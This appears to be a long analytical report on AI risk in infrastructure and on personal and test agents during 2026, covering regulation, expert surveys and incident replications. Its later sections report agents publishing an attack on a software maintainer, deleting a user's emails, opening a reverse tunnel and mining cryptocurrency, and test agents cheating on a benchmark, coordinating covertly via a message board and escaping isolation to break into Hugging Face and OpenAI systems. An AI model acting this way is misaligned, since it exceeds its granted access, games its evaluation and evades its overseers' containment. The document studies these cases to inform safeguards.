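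(*r* × *d*) / (*r* × *d* + (1 − *r*) × *f*).

If 1% of the generators are about to fail and the model detects 90% of failures, the results for 100 generators are:

| False alarm rate (*f*) | Average false alarms a month | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 15% |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even a model that correctly classifies 95% of healthy generators would raise mostly false alarms, because so few generators are about to fail. In their example, the agencies identify replacing equipment too early as the main risk. If the company replaced a $50,000 part after every false alarm, five false alarms a month would cost $250,000, half of the maintenance savings. If a mechanic inspected the generator first, at $500 each time, the same alarms would cost $2,500.

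The fictional company also requires that false alarms be rare and that alarms come with enough context for staff to act on them. Keeping false alarms rare matters for safety as well as cost, because mechanics may start to dismiss frequent alarms, as doctors do.

The company can try all this without letting the model control a generator, because the model only needs to read sensor data and maintenance records. A predictive model suits the task better than a language model. If it misses a failure, the company is usually no worse off than before, as long as it has kept up its regular inspections. The agencies also advise checking whether an established method would do the job before buying AI, and a simple vibration alarm might well be enough.

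### Khlaaf on nuclear safety

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that often criticises technology companies. Azeem and colleagues summarise her earlier work, which separates safety (a system does not harm its surroundings) from security (its surroundings do not harm the system). She separates both from value alignment, meaning that a system meets its intended goals, since a system can do that and still be unsafe.

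Khlaaf also objects to judging AI with methods that assume hardware parts fail at random. If each of two independent pumps has a one in a thousand chance of failing on a given day, the chance that both fail that day is one in a million. Two copies of the same AI model do not give this protection. A misleading reading that causes an error in one will probably cause an error in the other, so a backup has to work differently from the system it backs up.

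Khlaaf would instead assess the whole system within an operational design domain, the stated conditions it is meant to work in. Engineers can define such a domain for a model that detects wear in one type of pump, with limits on speed, temperature and load. A general-purpose language model accepts almost any text, so it is hard to say which conditions a test should cover. This is a strong argument against giving such a model control of a reactor, though a narrow predictive model could pass Khlaaf's test.

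Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, examine efforts to weaken nuclear regulation and speed up licensing so that new reactors can supply AI data centres. One project they criticise is a plan by Microsoft and the reactor company Westinghouse to use AI models to accelerate licensing (Red Hot Cyber, *Nuclear power entirely in the hands of AI!*, 2025). Guerra and Khlaaf argue that algorithms cannot replace a process whose many steps exist to reduce risk.

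Licensing documents help to set the limits that a reactor's operators and safety controllers later enforce, so an AI system used in licensing can affect the reactor without any connection to it. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* warns that even tiny errors can compromise safety thresholds, and that language models tend to overgeneralise scientific findings. It calls on the US government to ban generative AI, which produces text or images, from the permitting process.

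The case for banning language models is strongest where engineers would accept a model's analysis without doing the work themselves, because engineers who work through a possible accident may discover a hazard that nobody asked about. But a total ban would also stop them from using a model to look for contradictions in thousands of pages that people had already written and checked. That use could catch errors, provided the engineers did not assume the pages were free of errors whenever the model found none.

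*Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) warns that AI could introduce unexpected failures into reactors, create security weaknesses, and erode the skills of operators, regulators and researchers. A loss of skill among regulators would be especially serious, because they are supposed to notice when an operator relies too much on AI.

Nuclear regulators have so far preferred caution to a ban. American, British and Canadian regulators called the pace of AI development "somewhat antithetical" to the industry's slow and methodical approach to change, MeriTalk reports. They recommended continuous monitoring, clear documentation and a modular approach. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes a joint project to understand the opportunities and difficulties of such use, whose participants include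 regulators from France, Japan and Spain. The agency regards it as an early basis for common rules.

Early use has followed a similar approach. In November 2024 the owner of Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, announced that it was installing a language model to help staff search technical documents. This use would fit the business levels of the Purdue model. Its safety depends on staff reading the documents the language model finds rather than relying on its summaries.

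### Wooldridge on a Hindenburg for AI

In February 2026 Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, told *The Guardian* that commercial pressure was making companies release AI tools before anyone understood their flaws well enough. He thought this could lead to AI's equivalent of the *Hindenburg* disaster, the 1937 airship fire that killed 36 people and destroyed public confidence in passenger airships. His examples of what might do the same to AI included a deadly software update for self-driving cars and an AI-enabled hack that grounded the world's airlines.

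Khlaaf wants to keep unsuitable AI out of nuclear work, while Wooldridge also fears that one accident could make people give up AI that works well. This gives even AI enthusiasts a reason to favour restraint. For example, if a badly tested language model caused a blackout, a grid company might also switch off a predictive model that had reliably detected faults for ten years.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 supports part of Wooldridge's warning, because it showed that one supplier's mistake can disrupt many organisations at once. A faulty update from the security company, which had nothing to do with language models, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. But companies did not abandon security software afterwards, partly because they could not easily do without it.

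AI may be in a similar position. Airlines could replace airships with aeroplanes, but no single alternative could replace AI in all its uses. The *Hindenburg* comparison is therefore more convincing as a warning about hasty release than as a forecast that AI would disappear. People could even keep using an AI system after an accident because they depend on it too much to stop, which is the opposite of what Wooldridge fears.

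### How bad advice could spread through a grid

In August 2026, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviewed AI in critical infrastructure and examined how an AI failure would spread from one company to another, which Khlaaf's and Wooldridge's arguments do not cover in detail. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) covers the new abilities AI gives attackers and defenders, how attackers get in through data and suppliers, how failures spread between systems, how people lose control, and whether organisations can respond in time.

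They illustrate these with a hypothetical electricity company whose AI assistant helps diagnose faults and plan maintenance. The assistant reads manuals, incident reports and suppliers' notices. An attacker alters one of these sources, and during an emergency the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A tired operator with incomplete information accepts it because it looks like normal procedure.

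The action puts more strain on neighbouring parts of the grid. Meanwhile, other software reuses the same false information, so the operators take longer to find the cause. The supplier and the electricity company may also be unsure which of them should respond.

Like Bostrom's oracle, the assistant does harm only through the person who follows its advice. A one-way data connection would not stop the attack, because the operator carries the bad instruction into the control room. But the operator can still be a useful safeguard, and could first test the proposed switching in a conventional grid simulation that does not use the assistant's information.

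Thapa and colleagues define "bounded deployment" as limiting an AI system's authority, its connections and how far the consequences of a failure can reach. It also includes human approval and a way to undo changes. They do not conclude that operators should avoid AI, and their approach is less restrictive than AI Now's proposed ban. It would allow a licensing engineer to use AI if a mistake could not pass unchecked into the final safety case.

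The review also gives a reason to take seriously the larger accidents Wooldridge describes. If many companies use the same model or supplier, one altered update could affect all of them, even if their power lines and pipes aren't physically connected. Khlaaf's point about copies that fail together applies here across a whole industry. Companies could reduce the danger by using different suppliers, but they would have to check each one, and each extra supplier is another possible way in for attackers.

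Thapa and colleagues built their framework by coding published sources against 50 questions about how AI changes risk. This method is good for finding routes to harm that individual companies may overlook, but it does not measure how likely each route is. They also observe that much AI security research assumes transparent models and controlled tests, while infrastructure operators have old equipment, suppliers who reveal little and services they cannot stop for an experiment. A defence that works in a laboratory may be difficult to use at a waterworks.

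### What the energy sector could gain

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that AI could help find faults on power grids and shorten outages by 30 to 50%. A two-hour blackout would then last 60 to 84 minutes, which could matter a great deal to a hospital on backup power or someone using a breathing machine at home.

The IEA also estimated that sensors and AI could let existing transmission lines carry up to 175 gigawatts more. Wires sag as they heat up, so operators limit the current. A fixed limit has to be safe on a hot, still day, but the same line can safely carry more on a cool, windy one. If sensors and software can estimate the safe limit hour by hour, companies can move more electricity without waiting years for new lines.

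The International Energy Agency estimated that power stations could save up to $110 billion a year on fuel, operation and maintenance by 2035 if companies widely adopted existing AI applications. It cautioned that wide adoption was not assured. Some of the benefit would come from installing sensors, whether or not AI analysed their readings.

Companies have reported smaller gains from systems already in use. According to a 2023 IEA article, the Italian energy company Enel put vibration sensors on power lines and used machine learning to identify problems, and outages on those lines fell by 15%. In 2019 DeepMind and Google said that forecasting wind farms' output 36 hours ahead had raised the value of their electricity by roughly 20%, compared with making no advance delivery commitments. These are the companies' own results, and neither comes from a controlled comparison like the later tests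 of cooling systems at a university and a shopping complex.

| Use | Figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding grid faults | Outages 30 to 50% shorter | IEA estimate |
| Adjusting transmission limits | Up to 175 gigawatts of extra capacity | IEA estimate |
| Running and maintaining power stations | Up to $110 billion a year by 2035 | IEA estimate for wide adoption |
| Monitoring power lines | 15% fewer outages on monitored lines | Result reported by Enel |
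| Forecasting wind power | About 20% more value | Result reported by DeepMind and Google |

Enel's system and the wind forecasts used predictive models, while the warnings from Pappas, Azeem and colleagues, and the nine agencies mainly concern language models. A grid company could therefore keep language models away from its controls and still get most of the gains companies have measured so far. Many of these uses also require little or no authority to control equipment. For example, a system that locates a broken line can direct a repair crew to it without being able to switch the power back on.

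Predictive models can still be unsafe in some uses. The nine agencies warn that a model can become less accurate as equipment or working practices change. If a model overestimates how much current a power line can carry, the wires may sag into trees and start a fire. Operators can reduce this risk by setting a maximum current that the model cannot change.

Restraint also has a drawback when a system needs authority to act in order to be useful. Software that automatically reroutes electricity around a fault may restore power in seconds, while an operator needs several minutes to check each proposal. Conventional automation already does this rerouting on some grids, so AI is more fairly compared with that automation than with a human operator.

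### What European and Montana law require

The European Union's AI Act allows AI in critical infrastructure but treats some uses as high-risk. Annex III lists AI systems intended as "safety components" in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or "the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity". This probably includes a safety system for a city's heating network, but not the boiler controls in a single apartment block.

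As adopted in 2024, the Act defined a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. An accompanying explanatory passage describes safety components as protecting infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, and gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure. It is therefore somewhat unclear whether an AI system that runs a town's pumps counts as a safety component. Its failure could endanger people, which fits the definition, but the waterworks might not function without it.

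Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep records, and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. They must also design the system so that a person can oversee it and stop it safely. The organisation using it must assign this oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority. These duties resemble much of the nine agencies' voluntary advice, but regulators can fine companies that ignore the duties.

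The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force that July, delayed them until 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed were not ready, which is a fair reason for delay because a water company would struggle to prove that it meets an unwritten standard.

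But the delay's effects may last beyond 2027. As adopted, the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in service when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A private company that installs an AI safety system during the delay might therefore avoid the new duties until it makes such a change. Public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030 for the systems they use.

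Montana took a different approach in April 2025 with its Right to Compute Act. The law mainly protects people's freedom to own and use computers, and lets the state restrict lawful uses only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. It also covers critical infrastructure that an AI system controls "in whole or in part". Whoever deploys such a system must develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

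Some descriptions make the law sound stricter than it is. As introduced, the bill would have required operators to be able to disable the AI system and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time, and to test their fallback plans every year. The legislature removed these requirements before passing it, and the final version requires the policy only after the system is in use. A Montana water company could probably comply by producing a well-written document, even if none of its staff could still run the pumps by hand.

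## January to June 2026: agents in wide use, and official advice to limit them

In early 2026, people were connecting AI agents to their own email, files and accounts in an evening, without the contracts, engineers and months of planning usually needed to connect AI to a power station. The best known of these agents was OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger had first released as Clawdbot. By early February, its page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had more than 100,000 stars, which are a rough measure of interest rather than use.

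### Personal agents and their early critics

OpenClaw receives requests through an ordinary messaging app and carries them out on a computer that stays switched on. It also starts up at regular intervals to look for unfinished work, so it can act without a new request. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) says that it can control a browser in which its owner has already logged in. It can therefore reach much of what the owner can, including private accounts and paid newspapers.

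An owner might ask such an agent to sort her mail overnight, move a dentist appointment and pay a phone bill. An agent that can do all this meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft.

In early February the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-time critic of companies' claims about language models, called OpenClaw a disaster waiting to happen. He told anyone who cared about device security or data privacy not to use it. Citing the security researcher Nathan Hamiel, he warned that an agent acting as the user is not constrained by the barriers that operating systems and browsers put between programs. Whittaker had made the same point about her concert-booking agent.

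Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, was more excited by the technology but gave similar practical advice. In late January he wrote with fascination about Moltbook, a website where agents posted messages to one another, and then said he did not recommend running such software on one's own computer. He had run his own agent in an isolated environment. In February he said he loved the idea of personal agents but did not want to give his private data and passwords to OpenClaw, a huge program that attackers were already targeting. He was more interested in smaller alternatives whose code he could read.

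Readable code would make it easier to find flaws in the program around the language model. It would do little against prompt injection, because that exploits the model itself, which nobody can check line by line.

### The cases behind "Rogue AI is already here"

In March 2026, University of Montreal machine learning researcher David Krueger, who founded a non-profit to oppose the race to superintelligence, argued that AI agents had begun to go rogue. He said three cases had happened in successive weeks and called them a pattern. Accounts from the people involved differ from his on the dates and partly on the causes.

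The first case concerns Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who reviews changes to Matplotlib, free software for drawing charts. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes his explanation that AI agents had sent the project so much poor code that it began to require a person who understood each change. In February an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, in response to a request that the project had labelled as a good first task for newcomers (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh rejected the code, and the agent published an article attacking him. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*, the agent accused him of discrimination and hypocrisy but later apologised.

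The agent's operator then came forward anonymously. According to a copy of Shambaugh's later post on Longterm Wiki, the operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it could not leak the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the article appeared.

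The operator had carefully limited the agent's access, but only where a failure would have hurt the operator. The agent was still allowed to publish anything about anyone without approval. This is the externality that Schneier described in the market for cameras. Requiring a person to read each article before publication would probably have prevented the harm.

In the second case, an agent deleted Summer Yue's emails. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* reproduces her posts of 23 February, in which she says the agent had worked for weeks on a test mailbox before she gave it access to her real one. When it began deleting messages, she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

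In *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, Çıtak (2026) attributes the failure to compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a task grows too long, the software compacts it by replacing earlier text with a summary. Yue's real mailbox held enough mail to trigger this, and the agent lost her instruction to wait for approval.

Krueger writes that the agent ignored her orders to stop and later admitted breaking her rule. PC Gamer notes that she typed several commands, including "do not do that", but never the word "stop" by itself, which would apparently have halted it. The agent's admission is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can readily produce a confession whatever the real cause. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent also promised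 not to do it again, but such a promise is worth nothing if the software stays the same.

Yue called it a rookie mistake, but the design was also poor, because a frightened user should not have to guess the exact word that stops a program. Her weeks of testing could not reveal a fault that appeared only with a large amount of mail, and Parnas had given a similar warning about software in general. If the mail account had let the agent archive messages but not delete them, she would have kept her emails even after the agent lost her instruction.

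The third agent was still in training. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by the agent's developers, says that security monitoring, not the training records, first alerted them to a problem. The agent had opened a reverse tunnel, a connection from inside the Alibaba Cloud system to an outside computer, which could let someone bypass the filters on incoming traffic. The developers also found that it had used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

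Of the three cases, this comes closest to what Krueger fears, because the agent extended its own access without authorisation. He says nobody knows why, and the developers' description of the behaviour as spontaneous does little to explain it. He is also right that the developers had no general duty to report the incident, but they did report it, and ordinary security monitoring had caught it.

The attack on Shambaugh appeared on 11 February, Yue's posts followed 12 days later, and the report on the third agent dates from December 2025. Three cases over several months, among a very large number of agents, do not show how common such behaviour is. They are better evidence for specific limits, such as requiring approval before publication, denying permission to delete and blocking unapproved outgoing connections.

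Krueger wants a global shutdown of advanced AI development, enforced by controlling or eliminating the chips it needs. He argues that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That may be a good reason for caution about much more capable systems, but an agent that lost an instruction while working through a large mailbox is weak evidence that an AI takeover is near.

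### Rebuilding reported incidents

News reports usually describe what an agent did but seldom establish why. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested the reported causes by rebuilding incidents on isolated computers. They collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and compared each with the most detailed source available. They corrected 76 records and found two that their sources contradicted. In one, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

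One of their replications concerns an agent made by the software company Replit, which deleted a customer's live database in July 2025. The customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. The reported cause was that the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. Wang and colleagues built one version with this shared database and another in which the agent's tests used a temporary one. They measured the effect of a hazard as

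P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed).

Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions without it. The researchers attempted 108 replications of 96 incidents and reproduced the reported harm in 89% of them. Five current models made the reported mistakes in 18 to 33% of sessions when the hazard was present, and in at most 1% when it was absent. Every replication contained a hazard that had already led an agent to make a mistake, so these rates do not measure how often agents fail in everyday use.

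Of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those cases, the agent did what its task required but missed an ordinary danger. Defences against prompt injection would not have helped, since there were no malicious instructions to find. This does not show that hijacking is a minor problem, because an agent that quietly copies private data to a thief may never appear in a news report, while an owner will notice a deleted database.

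Two safeguards, requiring the user's confirmation and tracking where data went, eliminated the harm in the researchers' tests. The tests ran automatically, so they did not measure how often a tired person would have approved the harmful action anyway. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence also helped all five models, and cut harm to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, harm remained between 83 and 98%. Such warnings are useful once somebody has identified a danger, so people need to share accurate accounts of incidents.

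### Advice from six cyber security agencies

In December 2025, agencies from several countries advised operators to keep language models out of safety decisions in industrial plants. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, representing five of those countries, published *Careful adoption*, which gives advice on agents in ordinary computer systems. It divides the risks into five categories and illustrates each with an invented example.

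| Category | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access or authority than it needs | An attacker takes over a tool used by a purchasing agent and inherits the agent's privileges |
| Design and configuration | A weak set-up lets an attacker go further | A customer support agent relies on permissions that the system checked only at the start |
| Behaviour | An agent acts in a way its owner did not intend | An agent that installs security updates also deletes firewall logs because an insider asks it to |
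| Structure | Faults spread between agents and tools | Agents pass unclear tasks back and forth until the system is overloaded, then accept one another's invented results |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an error | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and their separate logs do not show which was at fault |

In the purchasing example, the company reviewed the agent's permissions only at installation. Other agents gradually began to rely on its results, so the damage could spread beyond purchasing. The agencies recommend checking permission each time an agent takes a privileged action, issuing short-lived credentials, and preventing agents from changing their own privileges. For example, the company could allow the purchasing agent to pay one invoice, up to a fixed amount, within the next ten minutes. An attacker who took over the agent's tool would then gain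 much less.

The agencies' general advice goes further than these technical measures. They advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. On a strict reading, the company should not have let an agent approve payments at all. Yet in the same document the agencies recommend that high-stakes actions require agreement among several agents as well as human approval. They also acknowledge that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

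One way to reconcile these passages is to treat the low-risk rule as the right starting point and the detailed measures as help for organisations that go further. The agencies say organisations should put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature, but they do not say how to tell when that has happened. Agreement among several agents is also a poor safeguard if they all run on the same model, for the reason Khlaaf gave about identical backups.

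The rule also requires people to recognise a low-risk task in advance, which can be difficult. An agent assigned to sort a mailbox may also be able to delete everything in it. The agencies therefore want designers to ensure that an agent approved for low-risk work cannot move on to riskier work by itself, and they want people, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process is worth doing at all.

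### Is the advice consistent with using AI for defence?

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, published the same month, is much more enthusiastic. It warns that attackers are using AI to find and exploit weaknesses faster, leaving defenders less time to respond. Defenders can use AI to sort large numbers of alerts, decide which repairs are most urgent and check new code. In one example, an AI tool detects that a new feature stores what users type without checking it first. Conventional checks would probably miss this, because the code works as intended and breaks no obvious rule.

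The two documents agree about AI's authority to act. *Opportunities* recommends human approval for actions that have a high impact or change a system. It would let AI act alone only when the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible.

They are harder to reconcile on access. In another example from *Opportunities*, a company's red team, the staff who test its defences by attacking them, gives an AI model "relatively broad permissions" to analyse its systems, user accounts and known weaknesses. The model finds ways to combine several small flaws into a serious attack. That analysis would be extremely useful to an intruder, so the task is a sensitive one.

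A model that only analyses data has the same access whether or not it counts as an agent, and the harm from a leak would be similar. If it doesn't count as one, *Opportunities* and *Careful adoption* don't formally contradict each other, because *Opportunities* refers readers to *Careful adoption* for advice on agents.

The consequences of abstaining provide a better justification. A company that leaves purchasing to its staff loses some time, but one that takes a month to find a weakness its attackers can find in a day may lose its customers' data, and its restraint does nothing to slow the attackers. This is a good reason for an exception to the low-risk rule, as long as the exception has limits of its own.

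One of those limits should concern outgoing data. A security assistant has to read logs, and attackers can put text in them, for example by naming a file they send. *Opportunities* itself recommends safeguards against prompt injection through logs. Such an assistant meets two of Willison's conditions by doing its job, so its owner should remove the third by preventing it from sending information outside the organisation.

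### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts from 37 countries. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

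The experts considered 24 risks over five years. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks, and then assuming practical, cost-effective efforts.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without additional measures | Chance with practical measures |
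|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if nobody took additional measures. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, or severe damage to democracy, so a market crash that killed no one could count as one.

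It would also be wrong to combine the figures as if the risks were separate. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%.

Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not ask the experts for this combined probability and that the risks are probably correlated. For example, one AI-assisted cyberattack could count under several headings. The experts' individual estimates may also be too high. The experts specialise in AI risks and have no record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

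The experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were to each risk. Information, finance and national security were rated the most vulnerable overall. Health care scored highly for loss of privacy, discrimination and excessive reliance on AI, while hotels, restaurants and farming were among the lowest. One participant said the top three ranked there because AI is already part of important decisions in those sectors and failures have immediate, large-scale effects. These ratings support judging an agent's risk by where it works as well as by how capable it is, as Hendrycks and colleagues did.

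Excessive reliance and unsafe use ranked 20th for severity but eighth among the risks that most worried the experts. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed some of their concerns. That is plausible, because dependence on a system can make it much harder to switch off during a disaster it is causing, even if the dependence itself does not cause the disaster.

The panel considered users and the public most vulnerable, and held AI developers and governments most responsible for reducing the risks. A survey like this is good evidence of what informed people believe and where they agree, but it does not measure how often harm occurs. It also provides little evidence on whether limiting agents' access would help, because the researchers did not specify the practical measures or ask which would work.

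### The case for letting users' agents in

Pattison and colleagues worry instead that websites will shut out agents that people have good reasons to use. Krueger recalls in his article that Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened one of the co-authors, the philosopher Seth Lazar, with blackmail in 2023.

Many sites treat every automated visitor as a malicious bot and sometimes block it without notice. The researchers argue that this made sense for older programs that mostly copied prices or text for someone else's profit. An agent, however, can act for the account holder. It could compare prices, challenge an unfair charge or cancel a forgotten subscription, giving ordinary people some of the help that the wealthy get from lawyers and personal assistants.

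They propose three principles:

- Delegation: if a person may use a service, she should normally be able to authorise an agent to use it for her, within limits she has set.
- Transparency: agents should identify themselves and show that somebody has authorised them, and platforms should disclose which agents they block and why.
- Proportional restriction: a platform should restrict agents only to address a concrete risk, and should choose the least restrictive measure that works.

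Platforms could still act against fraud, excessive traffic or threats to other people's privacy. Pattison and colleagues accept, for instance, that Wikipedia was entitled to ban an agent that began editing and writing its articles in March 2026. They would not let a platform block agents to protect its own competing product, and they doubt that protecting advertising revenue justifies a block. These limits address a weakness in Whittaker's proposal that developers should be able to refuse all agents, since a large shop could use that right against its customers.

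Some platforms told the researchers that an agent answering one request may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person would. At their peak in 2025, programs collecting training data produced as much as 32 times the traffic of users' agents, by one estimate. A site that cannot tell the two apart has a good reason to block both. Identification would help, but only if dishonest operators found it hard to fake.

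Identification does less to prevent hijacking, because an agent with a credential proving that a customer authorised it may no longer be following her instructions. In the agencies' purchasing example, the attacker's payments looked legitimate because the agent's identity was trusted. A shop could reduce this danger by asking the customer to confirm large orders herself, which the third principle would presumably allow.

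The argument for delegation also relies on the assumption that an AI agent gains nothing for itself, unlike a friend who borrows a password to avoid paying for a subscription. But the company that runs the agent can benefit, even if the agent may not. Green's restaurant example shows how the company might use private information to sell advertising. Pattison and colleagues would treat collecting data for the developer as a breach of the user's authorisation, though users would often find such a breach difficult to detect.

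In reply to Mitchell and colleagues' case against fully autonomous agents, Pattison and colleagues say they do not support unlimited autonomy. They want authenticated agents that act within a delegated scope and have legal duties to their users. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Mitchell and colleagues objected to full autonomy, not to every agent.

The conflict with the six agencies is greater, because the agencies expect anyone who wants to connect an agent to show that the task is low-risk, while Pattison and colleagues expect anyone who wants to block it to show a concrete danger. Their standard accepts evidence from safety tests, so a platform would not have to wait for an accident. The standard works reasonably well for a shop that can cancel a mistaken order, but it would be a poor rule for a hospital's drug records, where the first clear evidence of danger could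 be a patient's death.

### What happens at a million actions a day

An agent's error rate may look low to each user even when agents do harm many times a day in total. Suppose one action in 10,000 does some harm. A user whose agent takes 20 actions a day would see one harmful action about every 16 months, but if all users' agents together take a million actions a day, 100 of those will be harmful. If use grows tenfold, developers must cut the error rate by 90% to keep the number of harmful actions the same.

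How much harm agents can do depends on whether people can undo their actions. In February 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which analysed nearly a million actions that agents had taken through its models. The company judged that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

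The next table applies the 0.8% figure to the hypothetical error rate. It assumes that harm is equally common among reversible and irreversible actions.

| Actions a day | Harmful actions a day | Harmful and irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | About 3 a year |
| 1 million | 100 | Nearly 1 a day |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 80 a day |

The true number of irreversible harms could be higher, because actions that nobody can undo may also do the most damage. Anthropic sells these models and used one of them to classify the actions. It also could not see all activity outside its own service, so it may have counted some people as supervising agents when they were barely paying attention.

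Still, if irreversible actions are so rare, people can realistically check them. At 30 seconds each, reviewing a million actions in one eight-hour day would take more than 1,000 people, while reviewing only the 8,000 irreversible ones would take nine. This is a strong practical argument for IMDA's advice to reserve approval for the actions that matter most.

Users already seem to be moving away from approving every action. Anthropic found that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often (in about 9% of its turns, versus 5% for new users). They may have learned to watch for problems rather than approve each step. That can work for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but interrupting an agent cannot undo an email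 it has already sent.

The benefits to businesses have lagged behind their use of agents. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than the year before.

The profit figures suggest that many companies could follow the six agencies' advice for another year, keeping agents to low-risk tasks, without giving up much profit. They do not show that agents are useless. Companies may need years to reorganise their work, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, and competition can lead them to pass savings on to customers instead of raising profits. Profit figures also leave out the time a person saves by having an agent dispute a bill.

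## July to December 2026: agents reach systems they were not given

Summer Yue had given the agent that deleted her emails access to her mailbox. From July 2026, AI companies disclosed a different kind of failure, in which agents entered the computers of organisations that had no dealings with them. Most of these agents were being tested, and their developers believed they had cut them off from the internet. The cases are therefore better evidence about whether limits on an agent work than about how much authority users should give one.

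### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can break into software to learn which safeguards they need before release. In July it ran one of these tests with weaker safeguards than in its public products, on isolated computers that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, whose own researchers had argued the year before against building fully autonomous agents. Most of the attack came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

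The best account of the scale comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone had discovered a way to communicate through a message board, and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, which was more than half of those that found the board but only a few per cent of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched.

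The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, collected credentials and took a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the models and data the company offers the public. The company had detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI, and reported it to the police before anyone knew whose agents they were. The agents then attacked OpenAI, and by 19 July they had full control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected.

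The attack did not help the agents. Most had already obtained the test's answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was even somewhat cautious. But some agents understood that they were going too far. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed that against its goal.

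OpenAI's figures point to one cause that would be cheap to remove. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these were impossible. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Task for task, the unsolved ones came up about 47 times as often as the others:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

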